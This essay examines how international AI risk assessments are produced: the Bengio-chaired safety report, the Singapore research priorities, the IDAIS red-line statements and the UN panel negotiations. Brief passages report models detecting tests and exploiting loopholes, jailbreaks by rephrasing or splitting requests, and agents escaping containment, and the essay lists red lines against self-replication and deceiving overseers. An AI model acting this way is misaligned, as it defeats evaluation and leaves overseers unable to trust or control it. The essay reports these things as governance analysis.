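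The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to chair the work, and offered to run the secretariat. Nobody founded an organisation or signed a treaty, and the statement gave governments no right to approve the text. Bengio and his colleagues have since published five documents:

| Document | Date | Contributors or subject |
|---|---|---|
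| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts, for the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts, for the Paris summit |
| First update | October 2025 | New capabilities and the risks they bring |
| Second update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts, for the New Delhi summit |

A yearly report soon proved too slow. The writers of the first full report finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) added a note warning that AI had advanced since the writers finished. He admitted he had been among the experts who thought one of the results was out of reach. An IPCC chair who wanted to add such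 a note to a summary for policymakers would have needed governments to approve it. In the first of the two updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) explained that AI can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks.

### Who writes the text and who comments on it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim and first full reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how outsiders reviewed the latest edition. Together they give this sequence:

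1. The Chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
3. A combined draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society groups.
4. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers take up comments "where appropriate".
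5. Panel members see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix that records their view.
6. The Chair makes the final decision on the content, including the wording.

Governments take part through the panel, which in January 2025 had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Some were scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Nominees can comment on the scope and the drafts. The Chair seeks consensus among them and decides himself if he cannot reach it. Nominees cannot delete paragraphs the way delegates did in Berlin in 2014, so a dissenting government can at most add a note to the text. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), set aside a page for "Differing views".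 The UK government's overview, *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated July 2025), still mentions this option.

The rules and the reports differ slightly on who has the final say over the content, though neither gives it to a government. Under the rules, the Chair alone makes the final decision, while according to the reports, the writers as a group had full discretion.

The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Their comments are useful because they know things that no outside scientist does, but they also have an interest in the conclusions. The rules call for openness about contributors' interests but do not require the secretariat to publish drafts, comments and replies, as the IPCC does, so outsiders have little way to check whether a company's objection softened a passage.

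The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint. The Institute also tests advanced models, so it helps to organise an assessment of a field in which it produces evidence. Bengio wrote in 2025 that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. No treaty underpins the report, so its independence from its host depends on that agreement. The UK government (2025) has promised the participating countries to keep running the secretariat until they agree on a long-term international home for it.

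### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 report to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more. The dilemma arises because AI systems change quickly and researchers need time to study their effects. The report focuses on "emerging risks", those from the most advanced systems, because the dilemma is sharpest there.

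Companies faced the same choice in 2025. Several tested new models before releasing them and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They could not prove the models were dangerous either, because it is hard to tell how much a lack of materials would still hold a novice back. They released the models with additional safeguards, which may turn out to be unnecessary or too weak. A government legislating on the subject would have had to rely on much the same evidence.

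Waiting will not necessarily produce better evidence. Models have become better at detecting tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The evidence is already solid for some harms, such as those from AI-generated images and video, but for others, especially those that may come with future systems, it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

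Agreeing in advance on what would count as enough evidence can ease the dilemma. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model is found to have a particular dangerous capability. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the 2026 forewords, singled out this approach. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they planned to manage such risks. Most commitments of this kind are still voluntary, and they depend on tests that a model may be able to recognise.

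The *International AI Safety Report* describes both mistakes, acting too early and waiting too long, without saying which is worse. That judgement depends on values, and Bengio's own remarks in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 show how hard it is to avoid. In the morning, he said that scientists who inform policy should claim only what they are totally sure about (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). In the evening, he said that policymakers need to pay attention to a potentially catastrophic risk even if scientists have only clues about it (transcript in Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026).

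Each principle is reasonable, but applying the first strictly would exclude much of what the second calls for. The IPCC faced the same problem when it left extreme projections of sea-level rise out of its fourth assessment. The Safety Report partly avoids it by presenting uncertain outcomes as scenarios and listing the gaps in the evidence. The UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, also warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that clear evidence may reach governments only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua.

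### How the writers word options and disagreements

Under the 2024 rules, reports must be "neutral on policy issues", almost the same wording as in the IPCC's principles. In practice, the reports describe what a measure does and where it falls short. The interim report, for example, states that there are technical methods for reducing risks that "developers can employ and regulators can require", but that all of them have limitations. This wording presents regulation as an option without recommending it.

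The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more specific about safeguards. It says that tricking a model into producing harmful material has become harder, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It also says that developers can make AI systems more robust by using several safeguards at once, an approach known as "defence-in-depth". A minister could reasonably infer that one safeguard is not enough, but the report does not say that the law should require several, or who should pay for them. In the example of voice-cloning fraud, this is like saying that call-backs reduce losses without saying that states should require them.

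The International AI Safety Report treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in a similar way. These models bring research and commercial benefits, particularly to people and organisations with few resources. But nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Governments disagree about whether to restrict such models, and the report includes points that each side can use.

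In other places, the International AI Safety Report comes closer to giving advice. Its discussion of future capabilities concludes that gaps in the evidence make contingency planning for several scenarios "essential". That is a recommendation, though few governments would object to it. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, praised it in New Delhi for not telling governments what to do, but noted that its sections end with "some nods to policy".

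Bengio would like to go a little further. At the same session he suggested a layer between the science and the decision, in which scientists, including economists and social scientists, would set out reasonable options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each. They would still not recommend one. This would bring the Safety Report closer to the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, where authors compare policies. It would also raise the question of who chooses the options, which caused the dispute over carbon capture in the IPCC's emission pathways.

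Forecasts are harder to word neutrally because experts disagree. The interim report said that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Readers could not tell how many experts held each view or how confident they were.

For the 2026 edition the writers drew on work with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They present four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical comparison:

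| By 2030 | What AI systems could do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly finish tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on limited computer tasks | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries |
| Progress continues | Finish many professional tasks that take a person a month, under broad direction | Moore's law for computer chips |
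| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios plausible and does not give probabilities for them. This makes it easier for experts who disagree to endorse the same text, but it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. A government could also quote whichever scenario suits its existing policy.

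A shorter passage in the report is more informative because it identifies who disagrees and by how much. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. These are pilot results, and they may reflect the two groups' habits as much as the prospects for AI.

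### From Seoul to New Delhi

The reports come out shortly before the summits, with forewords by ministers from the host country. The forewords let governments state their own priorities without altering the scientists' text. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, wrote in the interim report that he hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit both developed and developing countries. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom wrote in the 2025 report that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety", and called AI the defining opportunity of their generation. Vaishnaw wrote in 2026 that fair access to computing power and data was essential.

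The report's influence is harder to see in the summits' decisions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The summit's declaration called for inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe AI, as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Britain was running the report's secretariat at the time. Both countries could refuse the declaration without rejecting the report, because nothing in the summit's politics depended on accepting the report's findings.

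The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the report's findings would inform discussions at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that he did not expect treaties to emerge, but that the summits helped countries to coordinate informally.

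At the session on the report, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said she wanted to turn safety research into "operable guardrails", such as standards and laws, and warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a false promise of protection. The year before, Singapore had passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. She cited the law as an example of moving quickly when the need is clear, and did not credit the Safety Report. The report and the law address the same harm, but that does not show that one led to the other.

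Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Australia's industry department does so on its website, where the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the second edition and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that contributed. The page points officials to the evidence but does not base a rule on it. The Bletchley mandate did not ask governments to respond to the findings, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires governments to use their experts' reports when they review the treaty's controls.

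### The United States leaves the list

The first full report listed the United States among the 30 countries with a nominee on the panel. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, and the United States is the only country from the first list that is missing. Bengio confirmed when the 2026 edition came out that the Americans had declined to back it, although they had commented on earlier drafts.

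The American government has not publicly explained why. It may have objected to something in the text, but its earlier conduct suggests a wider retreat. A month after Vance's speech in Paris, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of members. Khan, the previous nominee, came from the same department and had joined the panel under the Biden administration.

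Backing the report commits a government to very little. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The American withdrawal therefore did not change the findings or much of the expertise behind them. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT still helped to write the report, and American companies still reviewed it. In a body that needed consensus, an American refusal could have held up the text.

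The US withdrawal matters more for the report's standing with governments. Several of the companies that build the most advanced models are based in the United States, and American officials have more power over those companies than anyone else on the panel. Negotiators who cite the report to American officials can no longer point out that the US government took part.

### Objections to the scope and the authors

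The 2026 edition drops the 2025 report's sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap between countries in AI research. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement the UN Panel, which covers broader social effects. The division avoids duplicated work, but it could give governments that care most about fairness or access less reason to read the Safety Report.

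Nelson gave a different defence in New Delhi, arguing that the report still looked well beyond catastrophes. It covers jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions, and she thought that such risks could damage democracy when they accumulated. She also thought that wrong diagnoses by medical systems deserved attention. But with its narrower scope, the 2026 edition has dropped the 2025 report's section on market concentration. Bengio, the Chair, told Transformer that the use of AI to create monopolies, or to help politicians tighten their hold on power, did not get the attention it deserved.

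Teo advised her colleagues in South-East Asia to begin with dangers that people already face, such as abusive images and cyberattacks, because otherwise the conversation "may feel too theoretical" and policymakers could lose interest. She was talking about regional cooperation, not the report, but her remark suggests that a government may read the report's chapters on those two subjects closely and ignore the rest.

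The writers come from a narrower range of places than the panel. The 2026 report names 33 writers besides the Chair, and almost all of those with an affiliation work for institutions in Europe or North America. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, is the clearest exception. Nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and other countries can comment on drafts, but this gives them less influence than writing would.

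More varied authors would not solve the whole problem, because a synthesis can only use the research that exists. Balaraman Ravindran, India's panel nominee for the first report, complained at the evening session in New Delhi that accounts of AI's social effects were "coming to us from the west" and that little was known about India. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that risks may take different forms in different regions, but saying more about them would require studies that do not yet exist.

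Bengio's public campaigning raises a further doubt. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, he described uncontrolled AI as an unprecedented threat and told the Council, "We must act now." He spoke of AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own. Seven months earlier, he and his colleagues had concluded in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as having no clear path to regaining control. The two statements are compatible under that definition, and new evidence had emerged by September. But a government that dislikes the Report's findings could use the speech to argue that the Chair had made up his mind.

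Bengio tries to keep his policy views separate from his role as Chair. When he told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he said he was not speaking as Chair. His main answer to the charge of bias is that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a group of scientists can catch one another's unsupported claims. The contributors say they disagree on several questions, large and small. But the rules let the Chair choose the writers and settle the wording, so this protection works only if he appoints people who will contradict him and listens to them.

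## Scientists' consensus statements without a government mandate

Governments commissioned the Safety Report, although they cannot block a sentence in it. Scientists have also written joint texts on AI risk that no summit, treaty or UN resolution asked for. At meetings in Singapore, researchers agreed on which safety problems most need study and tried to keep out of policy. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), by contrast, Chinese and Western scientists have asked governments to prohibit certain kinds of AI. No government had to approve either group's wording.

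### Singapore: what to study

On 26 April 2025 the Singapore government hosted more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries. Eight scientists, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft. They drew on the Safety Report and on research agendas from companies and government bodies, sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as a synthesis of points of "broad consensus". It describes no vote and no way of recording dissent, so readers have to trust the drafters' judgement of what most participants accepted.

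Everyone contributed in a personal capacity, though many worked for organisations with a stake in the subject, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the British and Japanese safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Singapore's government was more involved in the writing than other governments, as two employees of its Infocomm Media Development Authority helped to coordinate it, much as British officials help to run the Safety Report's secretariat.

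Song and colleagues covered only technical research on making AI trustworthy, not research on AI policy. They explained this partly by comparing AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information because a crash hurts both. AI developers could likewise share ways of measuring risk without giving up much of an advantage. An American company and a Chinese university can both want better tests for dangerous models even if they disagree about whether a law should require those tests.

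A list of research priorities is still a recommendation about where funders should put their money. In the example of voice-cloning fraud, the equivalent would be a recommendation to study whether call-backs work. This proposes no change to the law, but someone who worries more about biased lending decisions than about fraud would want the money spent elsewhere.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came from a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries and goes further towards policy. It adds a fourth area of research, on how societies can withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also wrote a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act on their own. One is "least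 privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs.

The main report is presented as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", but it opens with a note that sorts the priorities by policy area. The note includes screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and computer hardware that would let states prove they were keeping an agreement. Neither item is a demand for a law, but the note would be more useful to a government that wanted to regulate DNA suppliers than to one that did not.

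The authors also concluded that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods would not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". For AI-generated child abuse images, they judged the science comparatively mature and said that the main obstacles were common standards and getting developers to adopt them. A report limited to research priorities is least useful for problems like this one, where researchers already know much of what to do. It is also hard to report honestly that the main obstacles are standards and adoption without pointing towards regulation.

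### The dialogues: what to forbid

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Russell and Zhang convened it with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* compares such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which people from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments.

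The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, has now held five dialogues:

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI, with registration, audits and penalties to enforce them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergencies, proof of safety from developers and money for verification research |
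| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, and red lines that an international body could help to verify |
| London, 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Scientists at these meetings have said openly what developers should be required to do. After the first meeting, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quoted Russell, the founder of that Berkeley research centre, as saying that if developers cannot show that their approach is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

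The most detailed demands came from Beijing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
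- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. International auditors would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing the audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

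The Beijing red lines depend largely on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which somebody would have to define before anyone could enforce the lines. The signatories recognised this and called for tests that would put the red lines into practice. Two years later, the Singapore report still listed defining clear, workable red lines for loss of control as a research priority. Governments could have agreed to the Beijing list in principle without knowing which systems it would ban.

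The London meeting combined scientific assessment and policy advice more closely. The signatories forecast that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the same text they called on states to commit to joint prevention, so an official who disliked that proposal had a reason to suspect the forecast. They also drafted and signed the declaration within a three-day meeting, whereas the Safety Report takes months to write and sets out several scenarios.

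A signed statement also does not show how many experts disagree, because dissenters do not sign. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. He has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). IPCC authors would have to describe his view if it had significant support in the field.

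### Independent but not neutral

A text written without government control can still be political. Governments had no power over the wording of the Beijing statement, which recommends market penalties. By contrast, IPCC summaries recommend no policies, even though governments approve every line.

Government approval may help to keep a text neutral. A delegate whose country opposes a carbon tax will object to any sentence that favours one, and the objection carries weight because the text needs consensus. Independent scientists have no such delegates, so they stay neutral only if they adopt a rule and keep to it. The Safety Report has such a rule, and the scientists in Singapore set themselves a similar limit. The IDAIS signatories never claimed to be neutral. They are entitled to recommend policies, as the UN's temporary advisory body on AI did, and governments can use such advice as long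 as they know it is not a neutral assessment.

The difference between scientific assessment and policy recommendations is harder to see when the same people write both. Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang have all signed IDAIS statements and helped to steer the Singapore Consensus. The Shanghai statement lists chair of the Safety Report among Bengio's titles, although he has elsewhere tried to keep that role separate from his policy views. The overlap also makes agreement between the texts weaker evidence than it looks, because the Singapore drafters began from the Safety Report and some of them had already agreed with one another at the IDAIS dialogues.

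The signatories' independence from governments has limits too. They have included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai of a research academy under a Chinese ministry. Such people speak for themselves, but they are unlikely to sign anything their government would find intolerable. Their presence probably narrows what a statement can include, and it also makes the statement more interesting to officials in Beijing.

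### A proposal to use NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (October 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested a more systematic way to reach agreement without governments. He wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, to take on the task. He distinguished producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considered the Safety Report the best synthesis available, but thought its writers already had enough to do. The AI summits were, in his view, too political, and he contrasted Kamala Harris's priorities in 2023 with JD Vance's in 2025 to illustrate this.

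Bommasani borrowed most of his method from the IPCC. He praised its search for authors from different regions and disciplines, its reliance on discussion instead of votes, its standard vocabulary for uncertainty and its practice of recording dissent. He also endorsed its aim of informing policy without prescribing it. From these he derived three trials for NeurIPS:

1. A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and report at the conference.
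2. A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or reconcile conflicting results.
3. Debates on disputed questions would take place at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after.

The surveys would improve on a signed statement, because they would also count the people who disagree.

The main thing missing from Bommasani's trials was a role for governments. He attributed some of the IPCC's credibility to governments nominating experts and setting the scope, and some of its influence to their approval of the summaries. He expected that a process that convinced AI scientists would probably convince policymakers as well, helped by the conference's reputation. The Safety Report had eminent authors too, but the United States still declined to back its second edition.

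His two sample topics show how far such a process could stay neutral. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", and scientists could try to agree on which tests qualify. They could also study the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, and researchers disagree about how well computation predicts risk. Experts can estimate how many dangerous models a threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch, but governments have to decide whether the extra paperwork for harmless models is worth it.

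Bommasani expected some colleagues to object that a scientific conference should avoid policy, and answered that NeurIPS already accepts papers on it. He expected others to say that AI researchers disagree too deeply, since some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027 while others consider it a normal technology. He replied that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things, and that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too. This argument is persuasive for choosing tests but less so for catastrophic risks, because he conceded that a search for consensus tends to play down extreme outcomes and that AI experts disagree most about those.

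Bommasani was probably too relaxed about industry influence. Companies fund much of NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. He thought the conference could manage that influence in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But that approach, like the ozone panels' disclosure rules, would leave NeurIPS dependent on its funders.

### What governments did with the texts

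IDAIS has had unusual access to officials, especially in China. On the second day in Beijing, scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In July 2025, while the fourth dialogue was under way, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other guests of the city's World AI Conference, TMTPost reported. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cited the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking despite the rivalry between their countries.

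There is much less evidence that the texts changed any rules. In the series' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang, one of its founders, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, but he gave no example. Organisers of the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan around the time of the Shanghai dialogue. According to *Special Edition*, in Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, the plan contained detailed safety proposals, but their implementation was unclear. The timing does not show that the scientists influenced the plan, and officials had probably drafted most of it before the scientists signed their statement.

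The better-documented influence came through the people involved. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, to concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists had raised since the late 2010s. Some prominent Chinese figures took part in international forums such as the Bletchley summit while also promoting AI safety at home. On this account, meetings abroad helped people who already had standing in Beijing, and who signed a joint statement may have mattered more than its exact wording.

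An older series of unofficial talks had a more definite result. Brookings and Tsinghua have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare the two governments' meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander favour such talks, and the result they describe was a meeting rather than an agreement.

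Officials from several countries have contributed to the Singapore Consensus and could take its priorities back to their own agencies, but it is harder to find a budget that changed because of it. The first edition called for faster investment in safety research, and the second edition reported that investment in AI's capabilities was still outpacing investment in safety research.

Support for red lines has grown mostly among people who no longer negotiate, while those in office have been less supportive. More than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state or ministers, backed *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the French version of an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in 2025. Four days before the scientists' open letter of October 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal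 with rogue AI systems. The US government had just settled for voluntary commitments from the companies, which the letter's signatories considered inadequate.

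## The UN scientific panel on AI: how its independence was negotiated

Governments negotiated for eight months in 2025 about how much control to keep over the UN Panel. They kept the power to appoint its members and reconsider its mandate, but gave themselves no say over the text of its reports. Developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership, had wanted a closer link between governments and the Panel, and an earlier draft would have provided one.

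### From the Compact to a first draft

In September 2024, governments took up the UN Advisory Body's proposal for a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They promised "evidence-based" assessments of AI and a separate dialogue on governing it, but did not settle who would choose the scientists.

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They summarised the first consultations in the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025). The proposals at that stage would have had a selection committee oversee the choice of experts and let the Panel start its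 own research on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI.

The first full draft, in March, divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to define the research areas and oversee every report. The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, the same number from each of the UN's regional groups, to contribute to the reports but not oversee them.

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, went through this draft paragraph by paragraph in ICC (2025). It liked the small expert committee because the committee could move quickly, and it asked for members from the private sector, "where much of the expertise on AI lies". It also wanted the Panel to summarise existing research rather than do its own. The final resolution includes that limit, but others had also argued for it, including the people who proposed the AI safety panel in 2023.

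In May the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a stronger political role. An advisory council could have changed a report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and it would have approved the final text by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This would have avoided the veto that let a few delegations strip text from the IPCC's Berlin summary. But a bloc with two-thirds of the votes could have rewritten a finding that everyone else supported. The published drafts did not include the proposal.

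### Six versions of one resolution

Governments went through the March draft five times by mid-May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The co-facilitators then issued four revisions in about two months:

| Version (2025) | Who would choose the members | Governments' continuing role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Dialogue's co-chairs pass on participants' suggestions |
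| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected from governments' nominees and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the Panel input |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints | One exchange a year with the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two exchanges a year |
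| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two members per affiliation instead | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with both limits | Up to two exchanges a year |

The first revision of the draft resolution came closest to the IPCC's arrangements. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes a Plenary on AI that would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly and elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel. The Plenary would also have discussed the Panel's work and given it input, but CADE mentioned no power to approve reports.

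Three weeks later the co-facilitators removed the plenary and the committee. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that they had also added the word "non-prescriptive" to the description of the annual report.

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called this version "a clear regression". The group, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, objected to the loss of the appointment committee and considered the new procedure "more state-centric". That criticism is only partly right, because although the Assembly gained the final vote on the members, governments lost their plenary and their half of the committee. The Secretary-General gained most, since he would draw up the list. The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, which negotiates together with China, would not support the draft either.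 It wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies and a leading role for governments.

The Compact and the March draft included the term "evidence-based", but the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, omitted it. The third revision, which the United Nations published on 24 June, restored the term and added "balanced geographic representation" to the definition of the Panel. Geographic balance had been a criterion for choosing members from the start. The term "evidence-based" helps the Panel's credibility, and the reference to geographic balance helps its legitimacy.

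The third revision also changed the rule on conflicts of interest. The second had only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The third made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives, making it less clear which conflicts the rule covered. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed other additions, including a ban on UN employees serving as members and permission to consult outside experts.

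On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed if no government objects before a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The published text of this revision no longer mentioned nominations from member states. The resolution the Assembly adopted nearly six weeks later restored them, so at least one government had evidently objected. It required the Secretary-General to give these nominations "due consideration". The third revision had offered the same treatment to "other nominations", but the final text mentions only those from governments.

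### Two ideas of independence

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, described the underlying dispute in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. He wrote that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

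Oweke was a party to the argument, but other records support his outline. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (2025), warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities. These included a meaningful part in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework" for the Panel and the Dialogue. That is much firmer than Oweke's "tenuous", so the bloc may have wanted more at first than his wording suggests. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence.

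Developing countries had good reason to want the Panel tied to governments. Scientists from a few rich countries have written most of the IPCC's summaries, and the same could easily have happened on an AI panel without such a tie. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the Panel, later told the Assembly that independence had been contentious because developing countries know what it is like to rely on technology that others build and control. Richer countries could also cite the IPCC as an argument against the tie, because a few governments have used their role in approving its summaries to delete findings.

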